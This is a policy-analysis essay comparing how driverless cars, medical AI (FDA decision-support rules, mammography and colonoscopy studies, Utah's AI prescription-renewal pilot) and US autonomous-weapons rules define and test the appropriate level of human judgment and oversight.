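Waymo compares its crash rate with the average human rate on surface streets in the areas where it operates. The results therefore provide little evidence about highways, where Regulation 157 applies and where many people use driver assistance. Beating the average is also easier than meeting Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. If such drivers had half as many injury crashes as average ones, Waymo's 82 percent advantage would shrink to 64 percent. The one-half figure is hypothetical, but the results need some adjustment of this kind before anyone can use them for a British approval.

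In 2022, Waymo's researchers made a more demanding comparison by reconstructing fatal crashes in simulation and replacing one driver with either Waymo's software or a model of a human who is never impaired and never looks away. When the replaced driver was responding to someone else's mistake, the human model avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes and the software avoided 75 percent. That margin is much smaller than the software's margin over average drivers, and Waymo built both the software and the simulation.

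Outside evidence supports this but isn't fully independent. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. They found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries, results that the Department for Transport cites. Insurance claims are a useful check because they depend partly on who was at fault and do not rely on police reports. Waymo's advantage was almost as large over newer human-driven cars, many of which have modern safety features. But Waymo supplied the driving data, and no other driverless company has published a comparable record on this scale.

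These results come from a service that still includes people. When a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, such as a confusing arrangement of traffic cones, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path. Waymo says the car remains in control and can reject the advice. J3016 distinguishes this remote assistance from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes in real time. A remote assistant has more time to respond than a driver at 130 kilometers an hour because the car has usually slowed down or stopped.

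The crash figures include any good or harm these assistants do, so they can't show how well the software would perform without them. An assistant who wrongly tells a car that a closed road is open might cause a crash, and one who takes five minutes to answer might leave the car blocking an ambulance. A regulator could test assistants on recorded scenes with known answers, and measure their errors and delays separately from the fleet's crashes.

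In 2024 the IIHS studied crash and insurance data for Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that partial automation, in which a human supervises while the car drives, prevented crashes. There is much stronger evidence for automatic emergency braking, which acts by itself for a moment and otherwise leaves the driving to the human.

Comparing Waymo's cars with private cars that have lane assistance doesn't show whether removing the driver makes a car safer, because the two also differ in their sensors, maintenance, software and streets. Nobody has compared the same system with and without a supervisor. Uber's car in Tempe would have been more dangerous without its operator because it couldn't reliably recognize a pedestrian. Waymo had to build a car that could handle its own failures before it removed the driver, whereas the maker of a level 2 system can rely on the customer to handle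 the hardest situations.

Waymo's record shows that a driving system can have a lower injury rate than average human drivers without a person ready to take over within seconds. If a regulator cares only about crashes, the appropriate amount of human judgment inside such a car could be none. People would still choose the streets it drives on, approve new software, respond to its requests for guidance and withdraw the fleet if its safety record got worse. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether its system is ready and treats the crash data as a check afterward. To justify putting a supervisor back behind the wheel on safety grounds, a regulator would need evidence that the car and supervisor together crash less often than the car alone, counting the crashes that supervisors cause by taking over when they shouldn't.

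## How medicine sets and tests the clinician's part

Medical researchers have come closer than driving researchers to testing one system with different amounts of human supervision. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, software decided whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram, and the researchers later counted the cancers that screening had missed. US law also defines independent judgment by what a clinician is able to examine, which is rare. Medicine has scales of autonomy too, but they have done less to determine the clinician's role.

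### Scales for surgery and for billing

In *Medical robotics* (2017), Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots because cars already had such a scale and medicine did not.

| Level | What the robot does | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows commands, for example by scaling down a surgeon's hand movements | Controls every movement |
| 1 | Gives mechanical guidance, such as keeping a tool within set limits | Keeps continuous control |
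| 2 | Performs one task, such as sewing along a line the surgeon has marked | Starts the task, watches and intervenes if necessary |
| 3 | Works out strategies for a task and carries one out | Chooses or approves the strategy |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions, like a trainee surgeon | Supervises as a qualified doctor |
| 5 | Performs a whole operation | None |

Most robots in operating rooms are near the bottom of this scale. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared, or cleared again with new features, between 2015 and 2023. Lee, Baker and colleagues put 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Their version of the scale starts at level 1, so their level 1 includes robots that Yang and colleagues would put at level 0.

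One of the three robots at level 3 prepares bone for a new hip or knee. Its software designs a plan for the patient's anatomy, and the robot cuts the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor. *Surgery 4.0* puts robots that mill bone at level 4, along with lasers that reshape the cornea. It emphasizes that the machine removes the tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved a plan. But under Yang's definition, a level 4 robot makes medical decisions, and here the surgeon has already made the main decision.

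A hospital also can't tell from a robot's level how well it has been tested. Only 19 of the 49 robots came with clinical testing data, though these included all three at level 3. Lee and colleagues observe that the level 2 and 3 robots limit risk by having the surgeon decide which automated actions to allow. They doubt this will be enough for more autonomous robots.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has a scale for software, which it uses when it writes the codes that US doctors bill with. The number of codes classified this way has grown from one in 2021 to 43, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, has three categories. Assistive software supplies relevant data and leaves the interpretation to a clinician. Augmentative software turns the data into a new measurement, such as a risk score.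 Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion by itself, and the AMA divides it into three levels:

- Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a clinician must accept or reject.
- Level II software gives a clinician "a reasonable opportunity" to stop an action before it happens.
- Level III software starts treatment and continues unless a clinician intervenes. The clinician reviews how well it performs, typically over many interventions.

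Levels I and II resemble steps 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. "Reasonable" is another open-ended standard. For example, if software will raise a patient's insulin dose in five minutes unless the doctor objects, a doctor at a desk may have plenty of time to respond, but one in the middle of an operation may have no opportunity to.

### What a clinician must be able to examine

Since December 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA doesn't regulate it. The software must meet four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline. It must support a health professional, not a patient. It must also enable that professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so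 that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current, nonbinding guidance on these criteria, describes what a clinician needs for independent review. The clinician should know which patients the software is for, what data it needs, and how its makers developed and tested it. They should also see the relevant facts about the patient and be told if any are missing.

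In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure. It shows which guidelines the list is based on, how the patient's details match them, and whether any expected data were missing from the medical record. A doctor can check each step and might notice, for instance, that the record is out of date, whereas the bank clerk who had only a name and an "approve" button could not make such checks.

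The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The agency can therefore treat two nearly identical products differently. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from test results and smoking history, provided that a single prediction is clinically appropriate. But it regulates the same software as a device if the prediction covers the next 24 hours. It similarly distinguishes software that recommends care for chronic back pain from software that recommends care for back pain after an accident.

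Software that fails the test can still reach hospitals, but its maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. This is a sensible default because somebody else should check the software beforehand if the clinician has no time to check its reasoning.

The test still has no threshold for urgency. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA did not explain when a decision becomes "time critical". An official said at a public briefing in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail the test. A software maker could set a threshold by timing clinicians on sample recommendations, as the bank could with its clerks.

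Makers also don't have to show that clinicians review anything. The guidance suggests that some makers may need to do usability testing, but the official at the briefing said the agency had no specific recommendations about what kind. So the criterion mainly tests the software's design, and software can pass if it lets a clinician disagree for good reasons.

The agency is concerned about urgency partly because of automation bias. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the only research the guidance cites for this is a 2004 paper. Newer experiments suggest that automation bias is a serious problem in medicine and can occur without an emergency.

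### When the clinician's check weakens

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested grade that the researchers said came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
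|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the whole mammogram, so they had all the information they needed to reject a bad suggestion. Experience helped a good deal, but even the best group got more than half of the cases with bad suggestions wrong. The FDA would regulate a real version of this software as a device anyway, because it analyzes images, but the result is still a reason to be wary of any standard that covers only what the overseer is able to examine.

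The experiment probably overstates the harm such errors would do in practice, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong and no patient depended on the answers. If the very experienced radiologists behaved the same way with software that was wrong on only 3 percent of scans, they would grade about 81 percent of scans correctly, compared with about 71 percent at the experiment's error rate. But radiologists might check less carefully if the software were nearly always right, as the drivers on the Swedish test track seem to have done.

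Clinicians who work with AI for long enough may also lose the skill they need to check it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. After the centers introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, the doctors used it on some days but not on others.

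The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. This drop of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other explanations are harder to rule out because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Critics pointed out that the centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the patients may also have differed between the two periods. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved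 without it in the first period. Lost skill alone would not easily explain that, since the software was there to make up for it.

The study therefore gives a reason to look for lost skill but doesn't establish how much AI causes. A hospital could test for this loss by having doctors work without the software on randomly chosen days and tracking their detection rates for years. This test matters most where doctors must be able to work alone, for instance when the software fails or can't recognize a kind of growth.

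### A diagnosis without a clinician

If a clinician's check is unreliable, one alternative is to remove it and test the machine by itself. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and many patients don't get the yearly eye examination that would catch the damage early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR, software that decides from photographs of the eye whether to refer a patient to a specialist, without a clinician interpreting the photographs.

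The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites in the United States. Ordinary staff took the photographs after about four hours' training. Specialists at an independent center, who did not see the software's results, judged the same patients from more detailed images. The software and the specialists both produced usable results for 819 patients.

Before the trial, the researchers set thresholds of 85 percent for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software identifies) and 82.5 percent for specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears). The software achieved 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity. The FDA authorized it in April 2018 for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the disease it detects.

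This is close to a complete operational standard. It has operating conditions, an outcome that independent experts can judge, and thresholds that the software could have failed to meet. But the software met the sensitivity threshold only narrowly. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true sensitivity could be below 85 percent. The lead author also founded the company that makes the software, so the independent judging is even more important.

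The thresholds also reflect a choice about which mistakes to tolerate. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 100 of them have the disease. At the trial's rates, the software would identify 87 of them, miss 13, and refer about 84 people without the disease. Human judgment would apply only to the referred patients. An eye specialist would examine them all and correct most of the false alarms, but nobody would look again at the 13 missed patients until their next screening.

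The trial had no group of patients whom doctors screened in the usual way, so it can't show whether the software is better or worse than a clinician. For many patients the realistic alternative was no examination, which makes a fixed threshold easier to defend.

### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial directly tested different amounts of human review. In Swedish screening, two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned half of the women to this double reading and half to screening with AI, which gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

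The risk score is one way to make oversight "commensurate" with risk, in the EU AI Act's wording. The trial tested whether this division of labor was good enough.

In the AI group, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and screening found 29 percent more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Hernström and colleagues (2025) counted 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other.

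Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that screening has improved, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone. A better measure is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported the trial's final results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The trial included 105,934 women, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 among the others, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

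ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12 percent reduction. But the difference was only about 11 cancers, and the confidence interval ran from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The trial was designed to answer a narrower question, whether the new arrangement was worse by more than a preset margin of 20 percent. It passed, though not by much. The margin corresponds to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, and someone had to decide that this was the most the researchers could accept in exchange for the time saved.

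Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, according to epocrates, so the higher sensitivity did not come with a higher rate of false alarms.

These results partly answer the worry that Dratsch and colleagues raised. The radiologists in MASAI saw the software's scores and marks, and some probably deferred to it when it was wrong. Any cancers they missed as a result should appear in the interval cancer figures, and the total was still within the allowed margin. The laboratory experiment measures how radiologists respond to an error, while the trial measures how much harm their responses cause when errors occur at their natural rate. A hospital needs to know both, because the amount of harm could change if it bought worse software.

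MASAI also can't show whether a scan with the lowest score needs a radiologist at all, because every mammogram in the trial had at least one human reader. The trial used one AI product in one country. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes it as the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results.

### Relaxing review as results accumulate

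Hospitals let trainee doctors do more on their own as their supervisors gain confidence in them. Utah is trying something similar with software. In January 2026 the state began a 12-month pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI can renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and it cannot change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signaled that it would not intervene.

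Doctors' review of Doctronic's AI prescription renewals in Utah is supposed to shrink in three phases, but accounts of the phases differ. According to Healthesystems, doctors first review renewals for 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, then retrospectively review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and finally check random samples. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review 250 decisions for each class of drug.

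If 250 patients each renewed one drug, doctors would see an average of fewer than two renewals for each drug on the list, and might never see some of the rarer ones. With 250 reviews per class, they would have a reasonable sample for each class, such as blood pressure drugs or antidepressants.

If reviewers found no harmful renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need to review about 3,000 renewals and find none harmful.

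In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's summary of the results, the AI recommended renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. A doctor agreed with about 655 of those and asked for more information on the other 65, which went to a second doctor. The second doctor approved about 43, leaving roughly 22 that neither doctor had approved. The AI sent the remaining 280 requests to a doctor without recommending renewal, and doctors considered about 87 of these referrals overly cautious.

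On these figures, the first doctor agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew, and at least one of the two agreed with 97 percent. The second figure is biased in the software's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed with the AI. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new symptom and the AI never asked, both doctors could approve a dangerous renewal.

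The state has some independent evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written after about three months, reports no serious safety incidents and rates none of the reported disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, but it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. It has since started its own review of the results, and in May its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records.

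Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the two sides later set up a joint working group. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the pilot's design, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

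That is an accurate description of the third phase. A doctor who reviews every renewal beforehand can stop a mistake, whereas one who reviews a sample afterwards mostly measures how often mistakes happen. If doctors check 10 percent of renewals, they will miss at least 90 percent of the mistakes, however careful they are. Pharmacists may catch some, since they can refer any renewal to a doctor. The AI will also continue to refer doubtful cases, so the errors most likely to be missed, as with eye screening, are those the software makes with high confidence.

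Sampling can still be justified, because doctors who approve hundreds of routine renewals may stop reading them, and a careful review of 50 could reveal more than a careless review of 500. The danger is relaxing review before the sample is large enough, or having no way to restore it. Utah can at least restore review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report each month how often doctors agree with its AI, and allows the office to end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

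In August, seven months after it began, the pilot was still in its first phase. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, and his fellow co-founder hoped to add injectable drugs. Either change would make the early results less useful for predicting the AI's later decisions. A cautious regulator would return the affected drugs to full review until doctors had checked enough of the new decisions.

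## How weapons review settles the level of human judgment

Directive 3000.09 already contains the precaution that a cautious regulator would want for Utah's prescription software. If the military substantially changes an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings, the old approval may no longer cover it, in which case senior officials must review it again. The directive leaves open what level of human judgment is appropriate, so the same officials decide for each weapon whether it allows enough.

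### Two rounds of signatures

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs three signatures before formal development and three more before the military fields it. The undersecretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third signature comes from the undersecretary for research and engineering before development and from the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A working group drawn from several Pentagon offices supports them, but an official named Horowitz told reporters that the senior reviewers are "ultimately making the call", according to Breaking Defense.

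Outside the largest programs, formal development begins only after engineers have finished a preliminary design and worked through the technology's main risks. A reviewer who thinks the operator should get more information, or get it sooner, may therefore be asking for a redesign.

The two rounds cover much the same subjects but require different evidence, according to the Department of Defense:

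| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities that commanders and operators need to exercise it | A demonstration has shown that the weapon, its interface and its training let them exercise it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon finishes within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate check |
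| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate check |
| Failures | The design makes them rarer and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and the program monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | The program has a plan for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that programmers can correct it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

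The first row matters most here. A designer can meet the early requirement on paper, but the later one depends on a demonstration, and the directive doesn't specify what that must include. A contractor could ask one operator to cancel one strike, when he knew in advance that he would have to. Or the army could put 20 crews through 50 simulated attacks each, with a wrong target in five of the 50, and require the crews to stop at least 90 of the 100 wrong attacks and allow at least 810 of the 900 sound ones. The three officials could approve the weapon after either demonstration, but only the second would show whether crews notice mistakes.

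The directive also does not specify how low a weapon's failure rate must be. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. The research undersecretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures.

### Which weapons skip the review

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

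- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at objects such as missiles and drones.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at objects.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming their electronics.

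The three senior officials do not have to verify anything about exempt weapons, but these weapons must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment and go through ordinary testing. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must also require programs to document why an exemption applies.

The first exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. According to Just Security, militaries field some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous, with only doctrine and policy limiting their autonomy. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which struck Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight after losing radio contact, pick out targets and detonate by themselves. A US version of these drones would probably count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. Russia's V2U drone, which can reportedly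 find and attack targets without an operator, would need both rounds of approval.

The Turkish Kargu-2 is harder to classify. Its manufacturer states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes, but some analysts concluded from a UN report that it had attacked on its own in Libya. If an American program proposed such a drone, it could avoid the review by promising to keep an operator in charge. Commanders would then have to keep one in charge, because the directive forbids them to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval. Somebody would still need records of each flight to check whether they had complied.

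Other systems, including mines, fall outside the directive altogether. The directive therefore doesn't help a soldier who lays a mine decide how long his judgment will remain valid. It also doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, which may include software that only recommends targets to a commander. *Just Security* points out that it isn't clear where AI agents that plan military operations would fit. The Pentagon could therefore review a drone's software more closely than the software that recommended where to send it.

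### Lawful weapons and supervised weapons

Senior review is separate from the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but has reviewed the legality of new weapons under its own policy since 1974. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

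A weapon can pass one review and fail the other. A drone that attacks any large vehicle might be lawful in a desert where only enemy tanks operate, even if its operator could not recall it, but the senior officials could still decide that this gave the operator too little judgment. Conversely, a laser designed to blind soldiers permanently would violate a 1995 treaty even if a careful operator approved every shot.

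Whether a weapon is lawful can depend on how much human judgment its use involves. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, and whether they can do so with a particular weapon may depend on what its operator can see and stop. A military lawyer might therefore approve a drone only for use at sea, or only with an operator confirming each target. Such a condition would turn "appropriate" human judgment into a specific rule for that weapon. But Additional Protocol I doesn't oblige states to publish their weapons reviews, so another country's lawyers could face the same question without knowing how the first ones answered it.

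### A process that outsiders can't check

The directive relies mainly on a process test, because it requires named people to verify a list of items before a weapon can proceed. Some items are design tests, such as whether a trained operator can readily understand the interface. Realistic trials can also serve as outcome tests if they count attacks on the wrong targets. A behavior test could be part of the required demonstration of human judgment, but the Pentagon could approve a weapon without one.

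Outsiders can read the questions reviewers must answer but not the answers. The directive does not require the Pentagon to announce that it has approved a weapon, publish the test results or disclose the failure rate it accepted. Secrecy has a purpose, because an enemy who knew that a drone stopped and called its operator whenever smoke covered the target would use smoke to stop it.

This doesn't justify keeping everything secret. The Pentagon could publish how many weapons it has reviewed, how many it has rejected, and how many planted mistakes their crews have caught, without naming any weapon. It could also let a security-cleared inspector from outside the department read the files. The directive currently limits the working group to federal employees and serving members of the military, and its members represent Pentagon offices.

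### An update without a public text

President Trump signed NSPM-11, which orders a new directive, on 5 June 2026, so the directive was due by 3 September, but no text was public by then. The memorandum requires the directive to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year because AI is changing quickly.

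Yearly review would partly answer the complaint that drafters cannot foresee new technology. A threshold that proved too strict would bind a ship's crew for about a year at most, which makes it less risky to set numerical thresholds. But yearly review would also let the Pentagon loosen the requirements every year, and if it did so in private, nobody outside could tell whether it was responding to evidence.

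The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which an engineer could test. The memorandum has no comparable definition of human judgment, and the phrase "appropriate human oversight" appears only in an accusation that America's competitors neglect it.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect service members and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. These changes can reinforce one another. A program that has to field a drone in six months has less time for the trials with real crews that would reveal a weak overseer.

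### Two levels that carry the same duties

Several senators tried to write the requirement into law in June. The bill that most shaped the Senate committee's text, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), came from the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It looks at first like the answer to the complaint that nobody has defined "appropriate levels of human judgment", because it states that for an autonomous weapon there are two such levels:

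- Level 1: the weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails to act as designed.
- Level 2: the weapon poses a moderate to high risk to human life or safety if it fails to act as designed.

Both definitions describe danger without describing anything a person does. A commander probably knows already that his missile's failure could kill people. Learning that it was at Level 2 would confirm this, but he still would not know whether an operator had to approve each target, watch the flight or be able to cancel it.

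The levels could still be useful if the bill attached different duties to them, but weapons at both levels go through the same review and testing. Level 2 adds a privacy assessment only for AI capabilities, a separate category that includes software other than weapons. The bill would be more informative with one more sentence, such as a requirement that an operator be able to cancel any Level 2 attack until five seconds before impact. Drafters would also need finer levels, since nearly every weapon meant to destroy something would fall into Level 2.

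The bill would also change who decides. The research undersecretary alone would verify a weapon before development, and would do so in consultation with the vice chairman before fielding. The policy undersecretary would no longer sign. But the first review would come before prototyping, when a redesign is cheap, and every verification would expire after three years.

The bill's exemptions go further than the directive's. The directive already waives senior review for supervised weapons that intercept sudden attacks by firing at objects. The bill would do the same, and would also exempt these weapons from its testing requirements and its general duty to ensure appropriate levels of judgment. The exemptions don't apply to the bill's separate ban on autonomous weapons using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, which holds unless another statute provides otherwise. Still, the Pentagon's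 directive would hold a missile defense battery to a fuller standard than the bill would.

### When an unsupervised weapon may be safer

One exemption covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary of defense could exempt such a weapon after reviewing it and finding it "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than verified alternatives with continuous human supervision. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, and any committee could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

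This test measures outcomes against a comparator, which the directive does not do. It requires supervision to be justified by its results, much as Waymo's record raises the question of whether a supervisor behind the wheel would help. It also submits the decision to people outside the Pentagon.

The comparison is flawed, though, because the secretary would compare the unsupervised weapon with other systems, which might have older sensors or worse software. Suppose a new drone picks the wrong target in 1 percent of trials by itself, while an old drone with an operator does so in 2 percent. The new drone does better, but with an operator it might be wrong in only 0.5 percent of trials, and the secretary would never find out. A fair test would run the same drone with and without its operator.

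Testers would also need about 2,300 trials of each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1 and 2 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. The army could run that many in a simulator but hardly with live missiles, so the result would depend on how well the simulator reproduced a battlefield. The exemption also doesn't specify who the weapon must be safer for. A drone that keeps its own side's soldiers out of danger but hits more bystanders could be safer or less safe, depending on whose safety counts.

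### Supervision "when appropriate"

Senator Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, describes the human's role more fully. Commanders and operators must be able to understand the situation in which the weapon operates, supervise and stop the weapon, and ensure that it complies with the law. The weapon must give operators enough information about its status and reasoning, and keep records of how it selected targets and what its operators did.

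Two qualifications weaken much of this. All the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the ones on supervision, termination and manual control also apply only "when appropriate given system design". If a company builds a missile with no data link, it can argue that an abort button would not be appropriate. The company's design choice would then determine whether a requirement meant to constrain that choice applies. A better clause would require a means of stopping the weapon unless the developer showed that including one would make the weapon useless for its purpose or less safe.

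Kelly's bill is stronger on evidence. Within 18 months, the Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to publish testing standards with benchmarks for the performance of "human-machine" teams, which is the closest any of the proposals comes to a behavior test. Before the military fielded a weapon that could work without supervision, the director would have to certify it, and an independent team would have to try to deceive it, for example by jamming its signals. Operators would take regular tests of their ability to identify targets by hand, which could reveal the kind of skill loss that researchers suspect among doctors who perform colonoscopies in Poland.

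The bill would also create a register of incidents, including cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. These near misses can show how overseers catch errors. If the register contained 40 wrong selections and operators had stopped 36 of them, the apparent detection rate would be 90 percent. The true rate could be much lower because unnoticed mistakes go unreported. If another 20 wrong strikes had passed as successes, operators would have caught only 36 of 60, or 60 percent. Planted errors avoid this problem because the testers know how many there are.

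A third bill, Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would make a "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI had contributed. This would make responsibility easy to trace. But the bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. This officer is supposed to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", but could be a general hundreds of miles away who never sees the targets.

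Schiff's bill also contains one of the clearest rules in any of these proposals. If an uncrewed weapon loses contact with its operator, it must not select and attack targets that an authorized operator has not already selected. An inspector could test this by jamming the radio link and checking whether the weapon attacks any other target.

### What Congress has done so far

The Senate committee's defense bill combines much of the Coons and Reed text with substantial parts of Kelly's. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill also bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban leaves "appropriate" undefined, as the directive's duty does, so a lawyer who could not tell whether a drone allowed enough judgment under the directive could not tell whether the ban covered it either.

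The committee assigned the office of operational testing to make sure that weapons work as expected under realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Good team trials need crews, simulators and analysts, so an underfunded office might have to check documents instead. Another part of the bill orders a study of whether using AI erodes essential military skills.

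The House version leaves more to the Pentagon and would require it to update its own policy, taking into account many of the same subjects. The House approved its bill by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams's July report, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). In the Senate, a vote to open debate failed on 14 July despite a majority of 50 to 46, because such votes need 60, and senators made a new motion on 27 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The two chambers would still have to agree on one text before any of these provisions became law.

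### How limits can stand in for context

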